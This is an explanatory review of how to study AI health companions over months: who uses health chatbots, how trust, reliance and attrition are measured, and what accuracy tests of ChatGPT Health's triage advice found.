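# AI health companions over months: measuring trust, motivation, use and emotional strain

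## What AI health companions are and why they need studying over months

An AI health companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses repeatedly over weeks or months for health information, coaching or support. The person types or talks in ordinary language and asks follow-up questions. Unlike a search engine, which usually treats each search separately, the companion keeps some record of the person between conversations, so a sore knee mentioned in March can affect a running plan in June.

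Whether a system counts as an AI health companion depends more on how someone uses it than on how its maker markets it. Someone who discusses their diabetes with a chatbot every week for a year has a companion in this sense, while someone who asks the same chatbot about a rash once does not.

Products fall roughly into three kinds. The most widely used is the general chatbot with a health space, such as ChatGPT. Its maker, OpenAI, announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company described a separate area where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. It said that memories from this area would never carry over into users' other chats and that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". A small group of early users got access first.

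OpenAI opened its ChatGPT health feature to adults across the United States on 23 July, and by then it had stopped trying to keep health conversations separate. More than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the health space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), because questions about food or exercise often came up in conversations about other things. A researcher who had collected only the chats from the health space would have missed most of the health use. ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation if the user permits it. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January.

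A purpose-built coach has a narrower role. Google (2026) moved its Health Coach out of public preview in May, after feedback from more than 500,000 users. The coach runs on Gemini, Google's language model, and is included in the subscription that used to be Fitbit Premium. Google presents it as a fitness trainer, sleep coach and wellness adviser.

People use emotional-support chatbots mainly for company or comfort. Researchers have followed Replika, an app that offers an AI friend, longer than any other. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reviews work by Xie and Pentina (2022), who found that distressed and isolated users could form attachment bonds with Replika when it gave them emotional support.

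These kinds of companion overlap. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that people begin to disclose personal worries to language models as they build trust, so a general assistant can accumulate sensitive information that nobody designed or tested it to handle over months. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a four-week diary study of patients seeking care, language models played emotional as well as informational roles.

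### Who uses chatbots for health, and why

Two 2026 surveys found that about a third of American adults use AI chatbots for health. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults in late June. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported that 34% of adults ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. KFF, a nonprofit health-policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and asked only about the past year. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (KFF, 2026) reported that 32% had used a chatbot for health information in that time, with 29% having asked about physical health and 16% about mental health.

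Neither question separates people who use a companion from people who asked about one cough. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* reports a KFF figure that comes closer, with 29% of adults saying they turn to chatbots for health information at least monthly. Compared with the 32% for a whole year, that suggests most people who use a chatbot for health go back to it, though self-reports of how often people use an app are rough.

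Younger, richer and better-educated adults are more likely to use chatbots for health. In Pew's data, 44% of adults under 30 do so, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. The share is 48% among upper-income adults and 28% among lower-income adults. Use differs even more by attitude toward AI. Among adults who feel more excited than concerned about AI, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who feel more concerned.

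Speed is the most common reason for using chatbots for health information in both surveys. Pew found that 28% of all adults use them to get health information quickly, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. Among the users KFF surveyed, 65% called quick information a major reason and 36% said the same about being able to look things up privately.

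Surveys seem to disagree about how much cost matters to people who use chatbots for health, probably because the questions were worded differently. In Pew's survey, 22% of adults, or about two thirds of those who use chatbots for health, said they use them because they cost little or nothing. In KFF's survey, only 19% of users said that being unable to afford a health professional was a major reason. People can like a free service without lacking an alternative. Being unable to afford a professional was a more common reason among users under 30 (29%) and users with incomes below $40,000 (32%). West Health, a nonprofit that polled recent users with Gallup, also found that 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past.

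Pew found that 47% of users consider the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% somewhat helpful. But many worry about the privacy of their data. KFF found that 41% of users had uploaded material such as test results or doctors' notes, and that 65% of those who had shared such information were concerned about its privacy. Because people share data despite these concerns, a questionnaire alone may not be enough to measure trust.

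People are more pessimistic about chatbots for emotional support. Kikuchi and colleagues asked all adults, whether or not they used chatbots, about people who turn to chatbots for loneliness, so most answers were guesses about other people's lives. Of those surveyed, 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt, 19% thought they do more to help, and about three in ten were unsure.

### Why one session or one survey falls short

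Interest in a new chatbot wears off. In an experiment by Croes and Antheunis (2021), reviewed in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people chatted with a bot seven times over three weeks, for five minutes each time. Participants became less attracted to the bot and disclosed less to it, and at the end they did not regard it as a friend.

People can grow more attached to an AI companion even as its conversations become less appealing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found this over four weeks with a language model adjusted to seek a relationship with its users. The study's core measure of attachment was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. A survey in the first week would have overstated the enjoyment and understated the attachment. The researchers add that the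 pattern need not be alarming, since excitement also fades in healthy human relationships as the bond deepens.

A single survey at the end of a study can also miss how participants' feelings changed. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), participants on average disagreed that they felt attached to the AI, with a mean of 2.58 on a five-point scale. Yet in one group of 89 people, 45 felt more attached at the end than at the start.

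Trust also takes time to measure because people can revise it only after they discover that an answer was wrong. If a companion wrongly tells someone with high blood pressure that a supplement is safe to take with their tablets, the correction may come weeks later from a pharmacist or a blood test. It may never come, because 42% of the people who asked a chatbot about physical health told KFF that they had not followed up with a health professional. Most people who rate their trust in the first week have had no chance to catch a mistake.

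Behaviour lags behind opinion too. *Bloom* (2025) randomly assigned 54 people to a physical-activity app with or without a language-model coach. After four weeks, the people with the coach believed more strongly that activity was good for their health, but their wearable devices recorded no clear advantage in activity. A four-week study cannot show whether that belief needed more time to become a routine or would never have become one.

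Some people also stop using AI companions, and a one-time survey of current users misses them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether.

Researchers saw the need for longer studies well before language models existed. In the 2000s, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard studied relational agents, which were animated characters with scripted small talk and empathy. They asked about a hundred people to talk with one that gave exercise advice every day for a month. A month is still a common length, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier work for four weeks as the minimum in which non-linear patterns can emerge. Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzæg surveyed 28 new Replika users every two weeks for twelve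 weeks, while the Character.AI study spans a year but has only two surveys. Researchers have had to choose between running long studies and surveying people often, though larger efforts are starting. Apple plans to recruit 200,000 people for one study, according to *Apple launches 200K-person study to examine how consumers use health AI* (Landi, 2026).

### The vocabulary of long studies

In a *randomised trial*, researchers choose at random who gets the companion. The people who do not get it, or who get a version without the feature under test, form the *control group*. Random assignment should make the groups similar at the start in age, mood and enthusiasm for AI, so a later difference between them is evidence of the companion's effect. Without it, a comparison of users and non-users would largely compare enthusiasts with sceptics, as Pew's 60% and 21% show.

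*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them choose how much to use the chatbot. People who spent more time with it socialised less with other people. Because the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, the experiment cannot show whether using the chatbot reduced socialising or whether people who already socialised less used it more.

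A *cohort* is a group, such as the Character.AI users, that researchers follow over time without assigning them a treatment. Researchers usually do this with a *repeated survey*, in which they ask the same people the same questions at set intervals. Each round is called a *wave*.

*Attrition* is the loss of participants over time. People can leave the research, as 743 did in the Character.AI study, or stay in it but stop using the chatbots, as 108 did. The researchers recorded the 108 as having zero use. For the 743, they applied a Heckman correction, a statistical adjustment that models who was likely to return and corrects the results accordingly. Such corrections rest on assumptions about people who didn't answer a second time. If many of the 743 quit because the chatbot had made them miserable, or because they felt better and no longer needed it, the remaining answers could make the chatbot's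 effects look better or worse than they were. Attrition also affects one-off polls that draw on a standing panel. Pew received responses from 86% of the panel members it sampled, but the rate falls to 3% once it counts everyone who declined to join the panel or has since dropped out. Pew weights the answers to match the population, but this corrects only for differences it can measure.

An *effect size* tells how big a difference is. Questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

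$$d = \frac{M_{\text{companion}} - M_{\text{control}}}{SD}$$

If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the companion group ends up 2 points less lonely than the control group, the effect size is 0.2 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means the average member of the companion group is less lonely than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and in a study of thousands even a trivial difference can be significant.

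Separating differences *between people* from changes *within a person* causes the most trouble in long studies. The invented figures below show two people's sadness over three months, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user: minutes a day | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Light user: sadness | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Heavy user: minutes a day | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
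| Heavy user: sadness | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 |

The heavy user is sadder by more than 3 points. Somebody who compared only the averages might conclude that every extra ten minutes a day adds nearly a point of sadness. But both people increased their use month by month, and neither ended the period sadder than they began it. The heavy user was sad already. Analysts separate the two patterns by splitting each person's use into their own average and their departure from it:

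$$\text{sadness}_{it} = a + b_B\,\bar{x}_i + b_W\,(x_{it} - \bar{x}_i) + \text{error}$$

Here $x_{it}$ is person $i$'s use in month $t$ and $\bar{x}_i$ is their average use. The coefficient $b_B$ measures how heavy users differ from light users, and $b_W$ measures what happens when a person uses the companion more than their own average. In the table, $b_B$ is positive and $b_W$ is zero. Even a clear $b_W$ would not prove causation, because a flare-up of illness can raise someone's use and sadness in the same month. But $b_W$ does exclude stable differences between people, which a single survey cannot do.

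### Six things to measure

Long-term studies of AI health companions need to track six things. *Trust* is the willingness to depend on the companion when a wrong answer could do harm. *Reliance* is the observed behaviour of acting on what it says. The most important kind of *motivation* is autonomous, meaning that people do something because they value or enjoy it, not because of pressure or reward. *Behaviour change* is what people do differently, such as walking more or taking tablets on time. *Emotional wellbeing* covers general mood, anxiety, loneliness and satisfaction. *Communication with clinicians* covers whether people see a doctor or nurse and what they tell them.

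OpenAI hopes that its product will help people take a more active role in their health, and developers of other companions have similar aims. The hope is that accurate answers will earn trust, and that trust will lead people to rely on the advice. Good advice and stronger motivation would then change behaviour, better health would improve mood, and people would arrive at appointments better prepared.

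Any of these links can fail. When people trust a companion more than its accuracy warrants, they over-rely on it, acting on its advice when it is wrong. In the Bloom trial, beliefs shifted without a clear gain in activity. Some links also run in reverse. Low mood can lead people to use a companion more, and a person who stops seeing a doctor because the companion seems good enough loses someone who might have spotted its errors. Using the companion may also bring distress or effort beyond what the illness causes. Researchers have no agreed definition of this emotional strain, but it could plausibly lower both mood and motivation. A study that measures trust in January and mood in June can't easily show which changed first, so researchers need to measure all six factors at every wave.

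## Trust: what it is and how to track it

Researchers who study trust in machines took their starting definition from research on trust at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important, and goes ahead even without being able to monitor or control it. So trust matters only where there is something to lose. Asking a companion whether chest tightness can wait until Monday takes far more trust than asking it for a soup recipe.

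John Lee and Katrina See carried the idea over to machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They defined trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. They argued that trust should be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much misuse it, and people who trust it too little don't use it even when it would help. Lee and See also wanted trust to have good *resolution*, meaning that it rises and falls with differences in what the machine can do. Someone who trusts a companion equally about recipes, lab results and chest pain has poor resolution, even if their trust is about right on average.

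Calibrated trust in an AI health companion is therefore high where the companion is accurate and low where it is not.

### What people confuse with trust

Trust is a state of the user, while trustworthiness is a quality of the companion. Mayer and colleagues split trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. For a health companion, ability is mostly medical accuracy. Benevolence is whether its maker puts the user's health ahead of other goals, such as time spent in the app. Integrity includes keeping promises about users' test results, for example. Researchers can measure accuracy without surveying users, by having clinicians check the companion's answers, and a trust questionnaire can't replace that check.

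Emotional attachment is a feeling of closeness, and a person can have it without believing the advice. In *Trusting and staying with AI doctors*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed 233 users of AI medical services in China. They asked separately about cognitive trust, the judgement that the AI doctor is competent and reliable, and about attachment. People who used the AI more scored higher on both, and higher scores on either were associated with a stronger intention to keep using it. Attachment accounted for more of the link between use and this intention than trust did. The results suggest that some people keep using the AI for the company rather than the advice, but the survey took place only once, so it can't show whether use came before or after trust.

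Unlike trust, satisfaction is a judgment of past experience and involves no risk. A user can enjoy every conversation with an AI sleep coach and still refuse to take a tablet it recommends.

Intention to keep using a companion is also a poor measure of trust, because people will use something they only half trust if it is quick and free. Van Velsen, Flierman and Tabak (2021), in *The formation of patient trust and its transference to online health services*, asked 93 Dutch rehabilitation patients how much they trusted their clinic's online portal, then collected a year of usage logs. Trust in the service had no effect on how often patients logged in or how long they stayed. Patients received the questionnaire after their first visit, so many were rating a portal they had barely tried. Later ratings might have predicted use better.

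### What the scales ask

The best-known questionnaire is the trust-in-automation scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that its actions will have a harmful outcome. The other seven express confidence, for example that the system is dependable. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve.

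The scale works for almost any machine, which makes studies easy to compare, but it has a drawback in long studies. One of its twelve statements is that the person is familiar with the system, and familiarity rises with use whether or not trust does. If someone's rating on that item goes from 2 to 6 over six months and nothing else changes, their average trust score rises by a third of a point. Researchers who use the scale over months should report that item separately.

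The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle developed for robots, gives a profile instead of one number. In the original version, people rate sixteen adjectives from 0 to 7, in four groups (reliable, capable, ethical and sincere). This suits a companion because a user may come to find it more sincere and less capable in the same month. People can also answer that an adjective does not fit. Someone who says in month 1 that "sincere" does not fit a chatbot, and rates it 5 for sincerity in month 6, has begun to think of it differently. This change will not show up in an average that leaves out the "does not fit" answers.

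Van Velsen and colleagues measured trust in health services with the Patient Trust Assessment Tool. Its 24 statements cover trust in the care organisation, the care professional, the treatment, the technology and the service as a whole. Patients who trusted their care team also tended to trust the portal, so some of what looks like trust in software can be trust carried over from elsewhere. A companion from a technology company has a brand but no care team, and the statements about the organisation could be used to measure trust in that brand.

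Many surveys measure trust with a single question. KFF's *Companies Expand AI Health Offerings, Even as Accuracy Questions Remain* (2026) reports that 69% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable information, but only 6% trusted it "a lot". Reporting only the 69% would hide that most of these people chose "a fair amount". A single question takes a few seconds to answer, so researchers can repeat it every week. Repeating a 24-statement questionnaire that often would ask too much of participants.

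### Why the same score can change its meaning

Someone who rates their trust at 5 in month 1 and again in month 6 may not mean the same thing both times. In the first month, "reliable" may mean that the app opens and gives sensible-sounding replies. By the sixth, it may mean that the advice about their blood pressure tablets turned out to be right. People's standards also change. Someone who has since tried two worse chatbots may rate the first one higher without depending on it any more than before. Quality-of-life researchers call such changes *response shift*.

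A common way to write the problem down is:

$$\text{score}_t = \tau_t + \lambda_t \times \text{trust}_t + \text{error}$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is how strongly the question reflects trust in month $t$, and $\tau_t$ is how generously people answer it at a given level of trust. Suppose real trust is 4 in both months and $\lambda$ is 1. If $\tau$ goes from 0 to 0.5 because people answer more generously, the score rises from 4 to 4.5 and the researchers report a gain in trust that never happened.

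With a scale of several items and a few hundred people, researchers can test for *measurement invariance*, which here means that $\lambda$ and $\tau$ stay the same from wave to wave. A single question isn't enough, because there are no other items to compare it with. The Dutch portal study shows that a questionnaire can work differently, at least between groups of patients. The questionnaire had passed its tests among people taking anticoagulants, but among rehabilitation patients one statement about trust in the treatment was barely related to the others, and van Velsen and colleagues dropped it.

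Questions about a concrete decision probably keep their meaning over time better than adjectives do. For example, "If the companion said a new rash could wait a week, would you wait without asking anyone else?" means much the same in January and June. It also fits the definition of trust more closely because it involves a risk.

The companion can change too. ChatGPT Health ran on one model in January 2026 and OpenAI had newer ones in place by July, so two scores from the same user might measure trust in two different systems. Researchers need to record the model version at every wave.

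### A simple model of how trust changes

Suppose a person keeps two running tallies, $a$ for good experiences with the companion and $b$ for bad ones. Their trust is the good share:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

This is the mean of a beta distribution, which statisticians use to represent beliefs about an unknown proportion. The tallies don't start at zero, because people arrive with expectations. Someone undecided might start with $a=b=2$. A serious error can count as more than one bad experience, and here it counts as three.

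| Event | $a$ | $b$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Eight good answers | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| One serious error | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Fifteen more good answers | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

The person needs fifteen good answers to regain the trust lost through one serious error. The model also predicts that trust changes fastest at the start. The first good answer raises it from 0.50 to 0.60, while the ninth raises it only from 0.83 to 0.85. A study that first measures trust after a month would miss most of the change, so the early questionnaires should be close together.

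A long-standing user's trust should fall only slightly after an error. After 80 good answers it is 0.98, and the same serious error lowers it to 0.94. That is reasonable if the 80 answers were on questions similar to the one the companion got wrong, but not if 75 of them were about meal plans and the error was about insulin.

The model does not account for topics, which is one of its main gaps. It also omits forgetting and the order of events, so an error on the first day has the same effect on the final figure as an error in the sixth month. Real users may well leave after a dangerous first answer and never see the good ones. The model also leaves out what people learn from news stories, friends and brands. It does not include need either, so it misses that a frightened person at two in the morning may depend on a companion they would rate at 0.4.

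Its most important assumption is that people recognise a bad answer when they get one. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $q$ the chance that the user notices a wrong one, and $w$ the weight of a noticed error. If unnoticed errors go into the good tally, trust settles in the long run at

$$\frac{1-q(1-p)}{1-q(1-p)+w\,q(1-p)}$$

Suppose a companion is right 75% of the time and its user notices one error in five. Of every 100 answers, 25 are wrong, and the user notices 5 of them and counts the other 95 answers as good. If a noticed error weighs the same as an answer counted as good, trust drifts towards 0.95. If it weighs three times as much, trust settles at about 0.86, still well above the companion's accuracy. Continued use makes the user more confident without teaching them how accurate the companion is.

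Most users probably can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (Mishuris, Murray and Pandita, 2026) cites a study in which patients gave high ratings to AI answers that reviewers flagged as potentially harmful, and could not tell them apart from the others. KFF notes that half of American adults told Pew they find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate. KFF also describes an experiment in which researchers invented a skin condition, "bixonimania", and posted two fake papers about it online. Within weeks the major chatbots were describing it as real and in some cases advising people to see an ophthalmologist. The chatbots no longer do this, but a user who got that answer at the time would have had little reason to count it as a bad one.

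### What moves trust over weeks

The model treats all good answers the same. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the manner of the answer matters. They built three versions of a WhatsApp physical activity coach on the same language model. One was instructed not to respond empathetically. The standard version relied on the language model's ordinary warmth. The most empathetic version picked out moments such as self-criticism and replied to them as health professionals do. Participants switched versions every week for six weeks, so each person used all three versions twice and served as their own comparison. They received reminders to chat every 48 hours.

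Each week participants rated the coach on a shortened Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust.

| Average rating | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 4.62 | 4.86 | 4.91 |
| Ethical | 5.14 | 5.11 | 5.00 |
| Sincere | 4.55 | 4.93 | 5.04 |
| Empathetic | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |

The empathetic version scored higher on three of the four, but the margins of error were around ±0.8 and none of the differences was statistically significant. The short form also has no item on capability, the part of trust closest to accuracy. Many participants didn't notice that the versions differed, though a separate language model rated the non-empathetic one as clearly less empathetic.

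Participants' intention to follow the coach's advice fell slightly over the study, but scores for the empathetic version improved by 0.011 points a day relative to the non-empathetic version on a five-point scale, or just under half a point over six weeks. Reported step counts rose over time with both versions.

These results come from 13 people, mostly women in their twenties, out of 33 who started. Of the 18 who did not complete the six weeks, half had last talked to the non-empathetic version and only 17% to the empathetic one. If people left because they disliked the non-empathetic version, the remaining ratings make it look better than it was, and the true gap in trust is wider than the table suggests. But people may instead have left because the coach was repetitive, as several participants complained, and the split may be due to chance in a small sample.

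Li and colleagues interviewed nine participants at the end of the study. All nine trusted the chatbot, and four trusted it more than they trusted humans. One participant had been afraid to give negative feedback on a stress exercise in case the bot got mad, which is a good reason to collect trust ratings outside the companion's chat window.

Memory seems to matter at least as much to trust as warmth does. In *GROW*, Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026) gave 30 undergraduates a coach that helped them set goals and scheduled check-ins in their calendars. The study lasted one week and had no control group or trust scale, so the evidence on trust is what students wrote afterwards. They trusted the coach when it followed up on earlier conversations. "It remembered that I had midterms and asked how I'm coping," one wrote. When trust broke down, they called the coach "robotic" or "shallow", but did not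 complain that it cared too little. Some students enjoyed its warm tone, but Shah and colleagues concluded that trust depended more on consistent follow-through than on warmth in any single message. Similarly, one participant in the six-week study complained that the coach kept treating an ankle injury as a barrier after being told it had healed.

Follow-through is good evidence that a coach keeps track of things, but not that it knows any medicine. Students can check whether the coach remembered their midterms but can't easily check whether its advice about a painkiller was sound, so there is a risk that they will trust its medical advice because it remembers things. After day four the students could stop using GROW, and eight did, usually because of coursework and in some cases because they had met their goals, so quitting isn't a reliable sign of distrust.

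Patients who see a doctor regularly have a better way to check a chatbot's answers. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 adults in Türkiye who had learned of their cancer within the past six months. Many used chatbots to understand scan and biopsy reports before a doctor could explain them, and one woman found out that she had breast cancer by uploading her biopsy report. Their trust was conditional, as they compared the chatbot's answers with what their physicians said and felt only temporary relief until a physician had explained things.

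In the model, these patients have a higher $q$ than most users. Each match with the doctor should add to the good tally and each clash to the bad one. The study can't confirm that trust grew with each match, because each patient gave only one main interview. The interviewer was an oncologist treating some of the patients, so patients may have played down how much they relied on a machine.

Trust is only weakly correlated with frequency of use. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed 812 psychotherapy outpatients at a German university hospital between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 245 had used a chatbot for their mental health, and 185 rated the experience from 0 to 100. On average, they rated understandability highest, at 72, and trustworthiness lowest, at 50. Patients who used chatbots more often gave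 somewhat higher trust ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.34), which means that frequency and trust share about 4% of their variation in ranks.

Even this weak link doesn't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. People may use a chatbot more because they trust it, or come to trust it through use, and those who lost trust may now use it rarely. Patients' ratings of usefulness, trust and emotional understanding also correlated strongly with each other, at 0.55 to 0.73, so the trust question partly measured a general impression. Some patients kept using chatbots heavily after a bad experience. Half of the 26 daily users who answered a question about crises had turned to a chatbot during a crisis and found it unhelpful.

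### Setting trust against accuracy

Researchers in these four studies did not check whether the advice deserved the trust it got, so we can't tell whether a rise in trust is good or bad.

The best-known accuracy test of a consumer product came from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The tests ran between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of the product's launch, when it used a model called gpt-5-mini thinking. The researchers wrote 60 short patient cases and entered each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had said the problem wasn't serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already decided which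 levels were acceptable for each case, and in half the cases only one was.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department. The 52% figure covers only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), in which the danger lies in how the patient's condition is changing. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health listed a rising carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign and then gave reasons to discount it. It made no under-triage errors in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis.

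Across all cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health was right about 66% of the time. A user whose trust was 0.66 on every question would be perfectly calibrated on average.

| Right advice | Accuracy | A trust of 0.66 is |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35% | 31 points too high |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93% | 27 points too low |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 77% | 11 points too low |
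| Go to an emergency department now | 48% | 18 points too high |

The user is wrong in every row. They can't fix this by trusting the companion less in emergencies, because they are asking it whether they have an emergency. Adding test results and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78% but did not reduce under-triage of emergencies, which went from 47% to 56%, a difference that chance could explain.

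ChatGPT Health was also inconsistent in showing crisis messages to suicidal users. In one case, a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills got a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal lab results. Citing Lee and See, Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that users can't learn when to rely on a system this inconsistent.

OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations with follow-up questions, and that the company did not design it to give a triage verdict from a single prompt. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reported a similar reply.

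The objection has some merit. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 original cases through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the same four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with Mount Sinai's exact prompt, 50% when they could answer freely and the cases were rewritten as ordinary patient messages, and 21% when they had to answer those messages with a single letter. All of the free-text failures were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which counted as too slow. Most free-text answers also told the patient to seek faster care if some further sign was present.

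So the test format changes the result a great deal, though natural conversation did not make the models look safer on these cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They noted that it had under-triaged one out of four emergency cases in the plainest variant of each, with no reassuring friend or trouble getting to a doctor.

Models have improved since. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer systems on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes GPT-5.5 Instant as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available,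 moving deeper into consumer health* reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's professional health benchmark.

A trust score alone can't show whether someone trusts the companion the right amount. If their trust rose from 0.5 in January to 0.8 in July, the rise may have been justified because the companion got better. If it stayed at 0.5, they may have gone from trusting the companion too much on urgent questions to trusting it too little.

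Researchers could measure calibration directly by putting trust and accuracy on the same scale. At every wave, they would give the current version of the companion a fixed set of questions in several areas, such as medicines, lab results and new symptoms, and have clinicians mark the answers. Participants would guess how many out of ten the companion got right in each area. Subtracting accuracy from trust gives a gap for each area, and if the gap shrinks, calibration has improved whether trust rose or fell. Guessing carries no risk for participants, so it measures belief in the companion's accuracy more than willingness to rely on it. Researchers should therefore also ask participants about a concrete decision.

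Mishuris and colleagues recommend pairing trust questionnaires with measures of behaviour, such as how often patients ask follow-up questions or seek confirmation elsewhere. A patient whose trust score rises but who still checks new medicines with a pharmacist is in much less danger than one with the same score who has stopped checking.

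## Usage and reliance: what logs show and what they miss

Use of the companion is the easiest behaviour to measure alongside trust. Without a questionnaire, the app's servers can record when someone opens it, how many messages they send and how long each session lasts. But logs cover only what people do inside the app, and most of what affects their health happens outside it.

Researchers use several overlapping terms for what people do with a companion. Suppose a man with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the diabetic range) has a companion that sets him a twelve-week walking programme. His *usage* is a count, such as opening the app on 20 days in March and sending 140 messages. *Engagement* also includes how attentively he uses it, so reading a reply and asking a follow-up counts for more than opening the app to clear a notification. *Adherence* compares what he does with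 what the programme asks for, so if he does four of five weekly check-ins, his adherence is 80%. He shows *reliance* when he skips a walk because the companion told him to rest a sore heel. *Habit* is doing something with little thought because a cue sets it off, such as opening the app whenever he sits down on the bus.

A person can use a health companion habitually without relying on it, for example by reading its advice every morning and ignoring it. Someone who asks it only one question a year relies on it a great deal if the question is whether to stop taking a medication.

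Even simple usage counts depend on how researchers define use. *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot* describes a two-week test of a sleep chatbot with 107 people, of whom 88 signed up (82%), 65 took up the programme (61%) and 44 adhered to it (41%). Part of the shortfall arose because many participants did not realise they had to start the conversation and waited for the chatbot to write first, which looked the same in the logs as a lack of interest.

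### The law of attrition

Eysenbach (2005), in *The Law of Attrition*, argued that in any trial of an online health tool, a substantial share of people will leave the study or stop using the tool before the end. He wanted researchers to study these losses instead of hiding them as failures. In one of his examples, 12 of 1,161 people completed a twelve-week online programme for panic disorder. In another, 97 of 19,607 casual visitors finished all five modules of MoodGYM, an online course for depression, compared with 41 of 182 trial participants. Eysenbach attributed the difference partly to research staff contacting the trial participants, so use in a closely managed study probably overstates use in ordinary life.

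He called leaving the study *dropout attrition* and abandoning the tool *nonusage attrition*, and each has its own curve over time. If a constant proportion of users leaves every month, the share remaining after time $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-kt}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{k}$$

where $k$ is the rate of leaving and $t_{1/2}$ is the *usage half-life*, the time it takes for half the users to stop. Real curves are often steeper at the start. Eysenbach cites a messaging system for heart failure patients that 26 of 58 patients used over three months. After one year 16 were still using it, after two years 8, and after three years 4. From the first year onwards the half-life was a year, but more than half of the original group had gone within three months. A single half-life would hide the difference between the people who tried the system and the few who settled into it.

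Later figures look similar. *From Prediction to Interaction* cites a pooled dropout rate of 43% for chronic disease apps and median 30-day retention of 3.3% for popular mental health apps.

Studies don't always separate the two kinds of attrition, stopping use and stopping the questionnaires. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed users of Clare, a mental health chatbot that people can phone or text. Of 348 active users, 53 met the criteria for the four-week analysis and 21 (6%) for the eight-week one. Those criteria excluded people who kept using Clare but didn't complete the questionnaires, so the share still using it at eight weeks may have been higher than 6%.

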